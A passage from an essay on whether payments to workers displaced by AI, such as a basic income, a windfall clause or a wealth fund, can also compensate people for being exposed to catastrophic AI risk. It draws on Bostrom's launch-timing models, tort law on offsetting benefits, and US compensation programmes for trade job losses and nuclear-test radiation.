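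Even if there is a good enough reason to run the machine, the neighbour should make it as safe as he reasonably can. Suppose a $1 million valve would cut the chance of an explosion from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, reducing the expected number of deaths from 50 to five. If he gave the $1 million to the 5,000 residents instead, they would get $200 each and still face the original danger. Hardly anyone would choose the $200, and he could not assume that the residents had chosen it if he did not ask them.

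The neighbour should also ask for consent. McCarthy holds that a person about to infringe someone's right should usually seek her consent, even if the good that would result permits him to go ahead without it. He makes an exception when asking would be too burdensome. The neighbour could ask everyone by calling a meeting. An AI company can't get permission from eight billion people, and if it needed everyone's permission, one holdout could block everything. But it would be strange if a company had less of a duty to ask because it was endangering more people. The exception also covers only risks already justified by the good the activity does, so a company can't use it to avoid the earlier question of whether it should stop.

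A vote would be more practical than asking everyone for consent, and elected governments could negotiate conditions for their citizens. This would be much better than nothing, but it is not individual consent. If 3,000 residents vote for the machine and 2,000 vote against it, the 2,000 have still not agreed to risk their lives, and children have no vote. Those who voted against it seem to have a stronger claim to payment than those who voted for it.

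On the view that money comes last, the neighbour fits the valve, holds the meeting, gets permission and then pays people for the remaining 1 in 1,000 risk. But he may do none of the first three. Suppose he refuses to stop, the town council won't make him, and he offers everyone $2,000. A resident who turns it down on principle is in as much danger as before, and the neighbour keeps the money. Philosophers who insist that money is the wrong response may leave her exposed to the risk with no compensation.

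This is a good reason for her to take the money, but it matters what she has to sign. A tenant can accept a lower rent because her roof leaks and still demand that the landlord repair it. The resident can accept $2,000 for the danger so far without agreeing to any more of it. If the neighbour will pay only people who give up their right to object, he is trying to buy their consent, and $2,000 is probably far too little. She could at least spend the money on moving away from the town, whereas someone who received $2,000 from an AI company would have nowhere safe to move.

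Money becomes more important once the year is over, because the neighbour can no longer stop last year's run, add a valve or ask permission. He can still admit that he should not have run the machine, and he can pay. On Thomson's view, the claims processor would have no right to the money, since he infringed no claim of hers. On McCarthy's, she would be owed whatever would have been a fair payment in advance, even though she is alive and well. If he wants to run the machine for a second year, he has to ask again whether he should run it at all.

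## The case for letting one payment answer both claims

Suppose the neighbour's machine makes electricity, and he gave every household in town free power during the year he ran it. When the residents find out about the danger, he says he has already compensated them, because the machine that put them at risk also gave them something valuable. He never described the electricity as compensation for the danger, but he doesn't see why that should matter. An AI company could make the same argument about a monthly payment or a share in a wealth fund.

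### A share for everyone who bears the risk

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) consider what governments should aim for if AI may come to far exceed human abilities. They give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If somebody builds such a system and it destroys humanity, she will die too. They conclude that fairness requires giving her "some commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well."

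The argument rests on the assumptions that the danger reaches people who have no part in the project, and that people who share a danger should also share the gains. It concludes that at least everybody alive during the dangerous period should receive "compensation or benefit-sharing." The word "or" supports a single payment, because it implies that a share of the gains is one way to answer the risk claim.

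Bostrom and colleagues extend the idea to other dangers in their Risk Compensation Principle, under which governments should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by other people's activities, in proportion to the harm they might suffer. This matters most when full compensation would be impossible afterwards, because the victim would be dead or whoever caused the harm would not have enough money or insurance. An AI catastrophe could meet both conditions.

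They add a caveat about innovation. Suppose a laboratory can earn $10 million from a new vaccine. The vaccine would also give other people $30 million in health benefits that the laboratory can't charge for, but the experiments would expose them to a danger that requires $20 million in compensation. The vaccine is worth making, since the total gains exceed the danger by $20 million. But if the laboratory has to pay the compensation and gets nothing for the health benefits, it would lose $10 million, so it doesn't make the vaccine. Charging for the harm an activity does to others without rewarding the good can therefore be worse than doing neither. AI companies could fairly cite this caveat, but it is a reason to be careful about who pays and how, and the government could still compensate the girl.

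She gets her share only "if things turn out well", and nothing in the future where the harm happens. Every payment for the risk of extinction has this limit, because nobody can spend money afterward. But a larger payment can make up for the condition. If $2,000 today would be fair for a 1 in 100 chance of death, a promise of $2,020 payable only if she survives is worth about the same on average.

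The condition is harder on people who die of something else before the gains arrive. The girl's grandmother may live with the danger for ten years, then die of a stroke without receiving anything. She would be better off with monthly payments that start now than with a share of distant profits, and in this respect a basic income is quite a good way to compensate people for risk.

The other difficulty is that the girl may deserve a share even if AI is perfectly safe. Bostrom and colleagues list "reshuffling", which is the claims processor's problem, as a separate reason from the girl's to care about how society divides the gains. Wages are more evenly spread than income from capital, so AI that replaces workers could concentrate wealth in fewer hands. It could also make some people's skills worthless while making other people rich.

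Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, give five reasons why everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. These include human rights, the unfairness of letting birthplace decide a person's prospects, and the knowledge contributed by people everywhere. The paper mentions imposed risk only in a list of further arguments that it doesn't develop. If the girl should get a share for those five reasons, a company that gives it to her may have paid her nothing for the danger.

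A defender of the single payment can reply that two reasons for doing something don't always require doing it twice. If a doctor on duty has promised a friend to look after his mother, she has two reasons to treat the mother but needs to treat her only once. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh combine their own five arguments in this way. They think none of them is conclusive, but that together they support a single conclusion, that everybody should benefit. Risk could be a sixth reason for the same share.

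This is a good reply as long as the reasons call for the same thing. By treating his mother, the doctor gives her friend everything she promised him, but Alma was still $300 short after Ben gave her $600. A "commensurate" share for the girl sounds more like Alma's case, since the word suggests that a greater danger calls for a larger payment. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also distinguish a claim to benefit from a claim to have the risks controlled, so a generous share would not give a company permission to be careless.

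The amounts might matter less if AI made the world extremely rich. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a world where 5% of output could give every person $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. The world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. A family in Azerbaijan with $40,000 for each member might not care how much of it was for the risk. The claims processor, with $1,000 a month and a gap of $1,300, has more reason to care.

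### A share of enormous profits

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a contract in which a company promises now to give away part of its profits if AI ever makes it richer than any company in history. Signing would cost little on average, because such profits are unlikely, but the promise would be binding if they came. OpenAI helped fund the report.

The duty works like an income tax with bands. The rates below are an illustration rather than a firm proposal.

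| Band of profits, as a share of world output | Share of profits in that band to be given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company's profits equal 2% of world output. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, then pays 1% on the next 0.9% and 20% on the last 1%. In total it owes 0.209% of world output, or about 10% of its profits. Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output in 2018, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only company above the first band.

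In another of the report's examples, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion. If ten billion people shared that equally, each would get $49 for the year. The fund could do more good by concentrating on the poorest people, but AI puts other people at risk too.

O'Keefe and colleagues give four main public reasons for the clause: helping people who lose their jobs, spreading AI's wealth more fairly, smoothing the transition, and setting a norm that AI should serve the common good. They describe it as a sort of "unemployability insurance". Catastrophic risk is not one of the four reasons, but they come closer to it when answering the worry that the clause would discourage innovation. They note that innovation can impose costs on the public, and hope that the clause would make companies bear some of those costs and would compensate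 the people who suffer them. If so, the same donation could answer both claims.

One payment can answer both claims only if the companies with the highest profits also impose the most danger. Critics of the clause object that high profits are not an externality. A company can reduce its carbon tax by emitting less carbon, but it can't reduce a tax on profits by making its model safer. One answer is that the clause works like a fuel tax that pays for road repairs. Burning petrol doesn't wear out a road, but heavy vehicles and long journeys use more of it, so drivers who do more damage generally pay more. Similarly, a model that can earn 1% of world output is probably powerful enough to be dangerous. People who give this answer can still accept that charging directly for the danger, perhaps through insurance, would be better.

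The comparison with fuel is reasonable for a weak model and a strong one, but not for two equally strong models. Suppose two companies each earn about 2% of world output, and one of them adds $1 billion to its profits by skipping safety tests. It owes another $200 million and keeps $800 million before tax. It would owe the same $200 million if it had saved the money on office rent, so the clause charges nothing for the extra danger.

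A fuel tax also misses electric cars, which wear out roads without burning petrol. Similarly, a company that loses money on a dangerous model, or gives it away, would owe nothing under the clause. No one would owe anything if the catastrophe came before the profits.

The clause could also stop useful projects. An investment that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% donation, if the company couldn't deduct the donation from its taxable profits. Many investors would turn that down. That would be good if the project were too dangerous to be worth doing, but the clause would discourage safe projects just as much.

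Even so, a defender could keep the clause as a way to raise money and set each person's payment by some other measure. Cities pay for injuries caused by their buses out of general taxes, but few people would say an injured passenger should get more when tax revenue rises. Windfall profits could pay the risk claim in the same way, but someone would still have to work out how large the claim is.

### Counting everything together

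Another argument is that the reasons for a payment don't matter, only a person's total prospects. These are all the ways her life might go and how likely each one is. Suppose the claims processor has lost $1,300 a month in wages and would accept the danger from AI for another $200 a month. By her own judgement, $1,500 a month would leave her as well off as she would have been without AI, which is full compensation by Nozick's standard. She would not need to decide which dollars were for the job and which were for the danger.

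This assumes that what she can claim depends on how well off she is overall. But if an aunt died and left her $300,000, her prospects might be better than they were before she lost her job, and the inheritance still wouldn't settle what anyone else owes her.

The argument can survive this objection if we compare her life with the life she would have had without AI. She would have inherited the $300,000 anyway, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Cheaper medicine counts if AI made it cheaper, and so does any money a company pays her because of AI. UNIDROIT's rule makes the same distinction for Alma's fence.

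Money is less likely to make up for danger. Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them immediately. Someone with 40 years left would live another 40 years on average whether or not she flips. Many might still refuse if heads also added a year of life or $10,000.

But a 50% chance of death is extreme, and people accept much smaller risks for modest amounts of money. A painter may agree to work on roofs for a few more dollars an hour. The total-prospects argument could therefore be right about a small risk from AI and wrong about a large one. People who disagree about the size of the risk will also disagree about whether such a payment could work.

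The argument is strongest before anyone knows who will gain from AI. An extra $1,000 usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so most people would benefit from agreeing in advance to share some of the gains. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to insurance. A single scheme could protect people against several kinds of bad luck without a separate policy for each.

However, they make a similar point about power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's, not even their own. A person's total prospects therefore include her chance of running her own life. If AI put that at risk, she might think no monthly payment was enough.

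This argument also counts against equal payments, at least at the amounts people usually propose. The claims processor needs $1,500 a month, so $1,000 leaves her $500 worse off than she would have been without AI. A colleague who kept her job and would also accept the danger for $200 is $800 better off. So even if the label on the money doesn't matter, we have to know what each person lost to tell whether it is enough.

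### If AI makes everyone better off

In the most ambitious version of the case, no payment is necessary because AI's benefits to people more than compensate them for the danger. Bostrom's 2026 paper is about when to launch superintelligence rather than compensation, but it provides the numbers for this argument.

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like a risky operation on a patient with a fatal heart disease than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people alive now will die within a few decades. Superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

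In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, they face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives and live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the average becomes (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. With a 10% risk, the average is 1,260 years. If success adds only 20 years, for a total of 60, the average is more than 40 as long as the risk is below about 33%.

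By these figures, the claims processor has lost $1,300 a month and can expect to gain centuries of life. If compensation is only for people AI leaves worse off, she seems to have no claim for the risk.

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk, and says his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. His later models allow for AI becoming safer while the world waits and people caring less about years in the distant future. Many of the results favour moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it fully.

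Even when people gain on average, some can lose. Suppose AI adds only two years to everyone's life and has a 10% chance of killing everyone at launch. A man with five years left can then expect an average of 6.3, so he gains. A woman with 60 years left can expect 55.8, so she loses more than four. She has a complaint about the risk even if he doesn't. Both would gain if AI added a thousand years, but nobody knows yet how many it will add. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

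It also matters who gets the treatment. Bostrom's paper sets aside most questions about who receives the gains. If a course of rejuvenation costs $1 million, the girl in Azerbaijan may face the danger without getting the extra years. Giving her the treatment free would be a far better payment for the risk than $49 a year, but someone would have to make sure she got it.

Whether a launch today leaves people better off also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the risk of launching is 50% today and falls by 5% of its current level each year. People have 40 years left on average if nobody ever launches, and 700 if a company launches today. The best choice under Bostrom's formula is to wait almost nine years, until the risk has fallen to 32%. That raises the average to about 774 years, including the people who die while they wait.

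A company that launches today can say it has given people 660 years, while its critics can say it has deprived them of 74. Nozick's standard favours the company, because people would be worse off if it had done nothing. But a surgeon who operates with a dirty knife when a clean one is in the next room can't defend himself by saying his patients would have died without surgery. Similarly, people may have a claim for the part of a risk that a company could have avoided, even if they are better off overall.

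A surgeon is also supposed to ask the patient. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should at least agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A defender of Bostrom can answer that Bostrom's paper helps the patient decide and doesn't tell the surgeon to operate without her consent. This is a fair defence of the paper, but a company couldn't use it to justify a launch that nobody had agreed to. A surgeon who cures a woman without her permission has still wronged her, even though she may have lost nothing that money could replace.

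Haggstrom also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model measures. He expects that an ordinary person, asked how large a chance of an AI apocalypse she would accept in return for living to 1,000, would think the question was crazy and wouldn't accept even 1%. A defender of the model could reply that some people haven't thought about how soon they will die otherwise. That may be true, but Haggstrom calls it paternalism to override their preferences on these grounds when doing so could kill everyone.

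People may care whether humanity continues. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. In his simple model, a 32% chance that everyone dies is therefore as bad as the certain death of 32% of people. The two cases are very different to someone who cares about the future, because in the second more than five billion survivors could have children and rebuild. Whose interests we count can change how much risk looks acceptable. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

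The claims processor might want grandchildren more than she wants to live for 1,400 years. Because she already exists, a company couldn't answer her by saying that it can't owe compensation to people who may never exist. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because young people who could wait may want an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake, while old people may want a later one for their grandchildren's. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive. If the claims processor mainly hopes for a family that continues after her death, a longer life may not compensate her for the risk to that family.

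Even if the net-benefit argument succeeds, it shows only that the danger needs no payment, not that a payment for lost jobs also covers it. And if centuries of extra life can cancel the risk claim, they can presumably cancel a claim for $1,300 a month too. A company that relies on this argument would have to explain why it still owes the claims processor anything for her job.

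## The case for two separate debts

We can test the displacement claim and the risk claim separately by imagining one AI that takes jobs but is not dangerous, and another that is dangerous but takes no jobs.

The first AI takes every job but is perfectly safe. Nobody can misuse it or lose control of it, and people still govern themselves. The claims processor has now lost her job in the shop as well. If anyone owes her for lost wages, they owe her more than before, but she has no risk claim because nobody has put her in danger. The second AI takes no jobs but has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. The claims processor still has her $4,000-a-month job, so she has no displacement claim. If endangering people creates a debt, she has a risk claim, and so does everyone else.

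Each claim can therefore exist without the other, but this doesn't by itself show that there are two debts. The doctor who promised to look after his friend's mother also had two reasons to treat her, and one treatment was enough. If the friend releases him from his promise, he still has to give her mother the whole treatment. The claims processor's case is different, because removing either reason reduces what she can claim. If engineers make a dangerous AI safe, she can demand only her lost wages from then on, and if the insurer rehires her while the danger continues, she can demand only payment for the danger. This is what we would expect if there are two debts.

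An AI able to do every job would probably be dangerous too. Job losses may add to the risk, because people with no work to withhold might lose their political power, and a permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe. But harms with a common cause can still be separate, as when a driver reverses through a fence and breaks the leg of the man behind it. Some less powerful systems come fairly close to the imaginary ones. A chatbot that answers calls for an electricity company can replace hundreds of people without endangering anyone's life, while a model that helps somebody design a virus may not replace anyone.

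An eighty-year-old retired surgeon has no wage to lose, so wage insurance would pay him nothing, but an AI catastrophe would kill him too. If payments for lost wages also settled claims for catastrophic risk, a company would settle his claim by paying other people.

A six-year-old is a less clear-cut case, because AI may take the job she would have had at twenty-five. But that loss is years away, while she is in danger now and has far more life ahead of her than the surgeon does. The developers' proposals don't cover everyone at risk. Sam Altman's American Equity Fund would pay the surgeon but not the child, and Elon Musk's gift of SpaceX shares would go to the child but not the surgeon. Neither would pay a child in Azerbaijan.

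A payment to everybody would solve this problem but create another. If everyone gets $1,000 a month, the surgeon can treat all of it as payment for the danger. The claims processor is in the same danger, but her $1,000 doesn't even replace the $1,300 she has lost.

### How large a single payment has to be

We can calculate how large a single payment must be to cover both claims. Let *V* be the value to the claims processor of the rest of her life in her old job, measured in money. Let *L* be the wages she will lose, *r* the probability that AI kills her, and *B* a payment she gets only if she survives.

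Without AI, she has *V*. With AI, there is a probability *r* that she dies and has nothing, and a probability of 1 − *r* that she lives, loses *L* and receives *B*. On average, she has

(1 − *r*)(*V* − *L* + *B*).

She breaks even if this is at least *V*. Dividing both sides by 1 − *r* gives

*V* − *L* + *B* ≥ *V*/(1 − *r*).

If we then move *V* and *L* to the right, and use the fact that *V*/(1 − *r*) − *V* equals *rV*/(1 − *r*), we get

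*B* ≥ *L* + *rV*/(1 − *r*).

The first term compensates her for lost wages and the second for the danger. If the AI is safe, *r* is zero and she needs only *L*. If it takes no jobs, *L* is zero and she needs only the second term, as the retired surgeon does.

Putting a dollar value on a life is a separate and harder problem, so this example uses points. Suppose the rest of her life is worth 990 points, she loses 20 points in wages, and the risk is 1 in 100. The second term is 9.9 divided by 0.99, which is 10, so she needs 30 points. A payment of 30 leaves her with 1,000 points if she lives, and 99% of 1,000 is the 990 she started with. If she gets only the 20 that replaces her wages, her average is 980.1, so she still bears the full expected loss of 9.9 points from the danger.

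A company can therefore settle both claims with one payment of 30 points, but not by paying 20 and counting it twice, as wages and as payment for the danger. This is a modest result. People who think that only a person's total prospects matter can accept it, because the formula adds up everything that happens to her.

The formula leaves out anything else she gains from AI. If AI also gives her better medicine, worth 10 points if she survives, the payment she needs falls from 30 to 20. That payment replaces her wages, and the medicine makes up for the danger. A company that counts the medicine against the danger can't also use it to reduce what it pays for her job. If the medicine were worth 500 points, she would need no payment at all, which is the net-benefit argument.

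The calculation also assumes that she cares only about averages. Many people would want more than 30 points before they accepted even a small chance of death. And it assumes that each extra point of money improves her life as much as the last, which can't be true of very large sums. If money could make her life at most a tenth better than it was in her old job, no payment would be enough once the risk was above about 9%, because a 91% chance of a life worth 1.1 times *V* is worth only about *V*.

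The formula has other limitations. It counts only her death as the harm from a catastrophe, so she gets no extra points for the loss of her family or of future generations. If people survived a catastrophe but permanently lost control of their world, they might still be able to collect *B* but find that it bought them very little. Using the formula also requires knowing *r*. Finally, even if 30 points would let her break even, she might not have agreed to accept them if anyone had asked her.

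### Payment only if AI succeeds

Most compensation reaches people after something has gone wrong, as when a fire insurer pays for a house that burned down. A share of AI's future profits would pay people only in years when catastrophe has been avoided. The money would go to people who escaped the harm, so it seems odd to call it compensation for that harm.

The reply is that a chance of gain is worth something before anyone knows the result. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning $1,000 is worth about $10 before the draw. If Ben owes Alma $10 and she agrees to take the ticket instead, he has paid her, even if she wins nothing. Similarly, a promise of money if AI succeeds can be valuable to everyone now in danger, including people who will never collect.

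This reply depends on David McCarthy's view that exposing someone to danger creates a debt. If he is right, a valuable promise made at the time of the exposure could pay it. If only the harm itself creates a debt, the promise is useless because everyone with a claim will be dead.

The raffle ticket comparison also has limits. Alma agreed to take the ticket, and she could have sold it at lunchtime, whereas Altman's fund would not let people sell their future payments.

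Making a payment depend on survival raises the amount needed only slightly when the risk is small, but by a lot when the risk is large. With a 50% risk, the claims processor would need 505 points if she could enjoy the money before any catastrophe, but 1,010 if she had to survive first.

But even if she survives, she is paid only if AI makes money. Suppose that if there is no catastrophe, AI has a 50% chance of commercial success. If it doesn't succeed, she keeps her old job and there are no profits to share, but she has still been in danger. To break even, she now needs 40 points if AI succeeds. Twenty replace her wages, as before, but the part for the danger doubles from 10 to 20, because in half the cases where she survives, she gets nothing for it.

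A share of profits therefore suits the displacement claim better than the risk claim. If AI fails commercially, fewer people lose their jobs, so there is less to pay for, but the danger may have been just as great.

American lawyers face a similar question when a wrongful act also benefits the victim. In *Offsetting Benefits*, Porat and Posner (2014) argue that a wrongdoer should get credit for a benefit only if the wrong made that benefit more likely beforehand. In one of their examples, a careless driver hits a woman on her way to the airport and injures her leg. She misses her flight, which crashes. The driver saved her life, but he still has to pay for her leg, because a road accident is just as likely to put someone on a doomed flight as to keep them off one.

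By this test, a share of AI profits could count towards the risk claim, since developing AI makes those profits more likely. But if the claims processor meets her future husband in the shop where she had to take a job, the AI company can't reduce what it owes her, because the meeting was a lucky accident.

### Replacing a wage and making up for a death

Even a large enough payment may be the wrong kind of compensation. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Goodin distinguishes two kinds. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends, such as someone to read to a man who has been blinded. Ends-displacing compensation gives people something different that leaves them just as well off overall. Goodin's example is a Mediterranean cruise for someone who has been bereaved.

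Money for lost wages is a very clear case of the first kind, because the claims processor can use it to pay the same rent and buy the same food. Money for a lost life is at best the second kind, and only for the relatives, so it can't compensate anyone if everyone dies.

Goodin thinks the first kind is better because it lets people continue with the plans they have chosen. He discusses the Roskill Commission, which was studying where to put a third London airport and asked residents what price would just make up for having to leave their homes. Eight per cent said they would not move at any price. Goodin thinks they meant that no amount of money could replace their friends, even if they would be better off in some sense with £5 million than with a £5,000 house. The government might still have had good reasons to build the airport, but it could not claim that paying these people left them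 with no complaint.

In that book's chapter *Theories of compensation*, he sorts public policies into three groups: those that are permissible without compensation, those that are permissible only with it, and those that are impermissible even with it. An example of the first is health inspectors closing a filthy restaurant without paying the owner. Replacing the claims processor with software belongs in the first or second group, depending on whether anyone owes her anything. Exposing her to a risk of death could belong in the third. If it is permissible, something other than the payment has to make it so, such as her consent or a very large benefit that no safer method would produce.

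Goodin still says we should compensate people as well as we can for things nobody can replace, though he admits that the money doesn't justify having taken them. He thinks it is right to pay £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper. Using that figure beforehand to decide whether a flak jacket was worth buying would be quite different. Similarly, an AI company that planned to pay people for the danger would not be justified in skipping a safety test just because the payments were cheaper.

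What someone would pay to avoid a loss can be a poor guide to how much money would make up for it. In an example Goodin takes from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, a woman would spend $5,000 on treatment to cut her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%, which suggests that she values a healthy breast at $100,000. For another $5,000, she could buy insurance that would pay her $100,000 if she lost the breast. She could reasonably refuse, because the insurance would not give her the breast back. Likewise, the claims processor may be willing to give up a lot to make AI safer but have little interest in a cheque of the same size.

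One objection to using Goodin's distinction here is that a small chance of death is not a death. People take dangerous jobs for extra pay, and most of them come home unhurt. Goodin would answer that these workers agreed to the trade, while the state, or in this case a company, is forcing one on people.

A better objection is that money can sometimes buy back the lost safety. Suppose AI adds 1 in 1,000 to the claims processor's chance of dying in the next ten years, and a course of heart treatment would reduce it by 1 in 1,000. If the company pays for the treatment, she is as likely to be alive in ten years as she was before. The treatment is means-replacing compensation for a risk to life. It works less well for a risk of extinction, because it does nothing for her children or for anyone else she hopes will outlive her. But it may be the best that money can do, and it is another reason to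 keep the claims separate. If a single payment is all she has to replace her wages, she will have to spend it on rent and won't be able to buy the treatment.

### Benefits to the same interest

Section 920 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law on wrongful injuries that judges often consult, covers wrongful acts that both harm and benefit the same person. The benefit usually reduces the damages only if it is to the same interest that was harmed, and then only as far as is fair.

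For example, a surgeon with permission only to examine a patient's ear operates on it. The operation hurts but spares the patient greater pain later. A court can subtract the pain avoided from the pain suffered. In another example, someone unlawfully locks a man up for two weeks, and newspapers then pay him large sums for his story. Those payments don't reduce what he can collect for pain and humiliation.

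The claims processor's position is more like the prisoner's. A basic income helps her financially, but the danger is to her life. If a court awarded damages for exposing people to a risk from AI, the rule would bar the company from subtracting a basic income she already received for another reason. A free cure for heart disease would be different, because it protects the same life that AI endangers. But the cure probably couldn't be subtracted from compensation for her lost wages.

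An exception applies when the harm and the benefit are both economic. If a false story that a surgeon belongs to a secret society drives away patients but draws crowds to his lectures, the person who spread it can subtract the lecture fees from the damages for lost income. By analogy, if AI made the claims processor's groceries cheaper, her savings could reduce a claim for lost wages, but not a claim for being put in danger.

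Money can still compensate for danger. Courts regularly award money for pain, and a defendant who pays it has compensated the victim for that pain. An AI company could likewise pay people for the danger and state that this is what the payment is for. The rule would only prevent the company from counting money people had received for something else as compensation for the danger.

Porat and Posner think judges should drop the rule. They complain that courts have never made clear what an "interest" is and don't apply the rule consistently. For example, when a doctor's mistake leads to the birth of a child the parents had not planned, most courts subtract the joy of having the child from the cost of raising it, although one is emotional and the other financial. They object mainly that the rule can make wrongdoers pay too much. If an act does someone 100 of harm and 80 of good, she is worse off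 by 20, and they see no general reason to make the wrongdoer pay 100 because the harm and the good differ in kind.

They would replace the rule with two conditions. The wrong must have made the benefit more likely, which is the test the driver failed, and the victim's benefit must not simply be someone else's loss. If a careless man burns down a synagogue and donors give the congregation $20 million to rebuild it, the donors have lost what the congregation gained, so the man still owes the full damages. It therefore matters who pays for a basic income. If taxpayers in general fund it, they lose what the claims processor gains, and the AI company has no better claim to deduct that income from its damages than the man has to deduct the donations. OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund could meet or fail this second condition, because the company has left open how governments and developers would fund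 it.

Even when both conditions hold, Porat and Posner would look for uncompensated losses. They imagine a forest ranger who loved being outdoors but can't do his old job after an injury and now earns more in an office. If the court awards him nothing for losing the outdoor work, it shouldn't give the person who injured him credit for the higher salary. A displaced worker who has more free time but misses her colleagues could make a similar argument. Porat and Posner accept that courts are generally right to be reluctant to subtract benefits, but would like them to do it more often.

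Their approach looks more promising for a single payment because they would let a financial benefit reduce what a wrongdoer owes for another kind of harm, but they would subtract the benefit only once. In the points example, AI harms the claims processor by 30 points, 20 in lost wages and 10 in danger. If the company pays her 20, she is still 10 short, whether we keep one account or two. Without the same-interest rule, the company has more freedom to choose which harm its money pays for, but it still owes the same total.

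### How governments have kept payments apart

The United States has compensated people for lost jobs and for exposure to danger under separate laws. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962, helped people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) reports that the program has served more than 5 million workers since 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) explains that the program was created because freer trade lowers prices and widens choice for consumers, while the harm falls heavily on particular industries and workers.

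A group of workers had to show that foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to their job losses. Under the rules in force until June 2021, the claims processor might have qualified if the insurer had moved her job to another country, but not if it had replaced her with software. Most of the benefits were for retraining and income during it. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead get half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. At that rate, she would have received $650 a month until the money ran out in the sixteenth month.

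A different law covers people who lived near nuclear tests. Under the U.S. Congress' *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025), which dates from 1990, the government apologises to people whose health it "put at risk to serve the national security interests" of the country. It offers them "partial restitution" for the burdens they bore for everyone else. A person who lived in Utah for a year during the main period of testing and later developed one of the listed cancers can claim $100,000. She doesn't need to have had a job there. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* page, she also doesn't have to prove that the tests caused her cancer.

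A uranium miner in New Mexico who lost his job to imports and developed lung cancer years later could have received both retraining for the lost job and $100,000 for the cancer, if he met the conditions of both laws. The radiation law subtracts some other awards from its payment, but only those for radiation injuries, so his retraining money would not reduce it.

Trade and radiation are different causes, while a single AI industry may both take people's jobs and endanger them, so this may prove little. Congress also probably had no theory of separate debts in mind and was responding to different groups at different times. But neither point easily explains how it treated workers' compensation, which covers people injured at work. If the miner wins a lawsuit over his exposure to radiation, the government subtracts the award from his $100,000, but it doesn't subtract workers' compensation for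 the same exposure. Congress therefore kept two payments apart even when they had a common cause. It didn't always do this. For soldiers and others who took part in the tests, the government subtracts whatever the Department of Veterans Affairs has paid them for the same illness.

The radiation law is a weaker precedent for paying people merely because they were in danger, since someone who breathed the fallout and stayed healthy gets nothing. The law also depends on having survivors, which is reasonable for cancer but not for extinction. But it does show that a government can accept responsibility for endangering people and pay them whether or not they lost wages.

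When programmes are separate, one can also lapse while the other continues. The trade programme stopped accepting new workers in July 2022, and the U.S. Department of Labor still can't take new petitions. A bill published by a House member in March 2026 would revive it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Meanwhile, Congress renewed and expanded the radiation law in 2025, and people can apply until the end of 2027. Few people would tell a steelworker who can't get retraining that a cheque for thyroid cancer makes up for it, whether the cheque went to his neighbour or to him.

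Climate finance shows what happens when nobody keeps the two kinds of payment separate. In the 1992 climate convention, rich countries agreed to give poorer ones "new and additional financial resources", which development charities take to mean money on top of development aid. Suppose a country gives $100 million a year in aid, as promised, and then promises another $30 million for the climate. If it keeps the total at $100 million and relabels $30 million of it as climate finance, it can report that it has kept both promises even though it has spent nothing extra.

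Something like this seems to have happened on a large scale with climate finance. CARE's *That's not new money* found that most of rich countries' reported public climate finance came out of their aid budgets. Oxfam and CARE (2025) say that countries still divert development aid to climate goals, which leaves less for the people the aid was supposed to help. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, uses the heading "Double-counted by definition" in a report on how to tell climate finance from development aid. A shared budget is also vulnerable to cuts. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) reports that total development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025 and that people now fear climate finance will fall with it.

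Some spending serves both purposes. A village clinic with solar panels treats patients and reduces emissions. If the clinic costs $1 million and the panels add $100,000, a government could fairly report $1 million as aid and $100,000 as climate finance. Reporting the full $1.1 million under both promises would be double counting.

An AI company could relabel part of its fund for workers as compensation for risk. Suppose it promises $1 billion to people who lose their jobs, and three years later announces that $200 million of this is for the danger it has exposed them to. It has then either cut the workers' money to $800 million or counted $200 million twice. People would need to know what the company had already promised for lost jobs to tell whether a payment for the risk was additional, so the best time to record that promise is when the company makes it.

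## How a payment for the risk itself would be set and paid

If an AI company decided to pay the claims processor for the danger, separately from anything it paid for her lost job, it would have to put a price on that danger. Governments already put prices on small risks of death to decide whether a crash barrier or a cleaner factory chimney is worth the cost.

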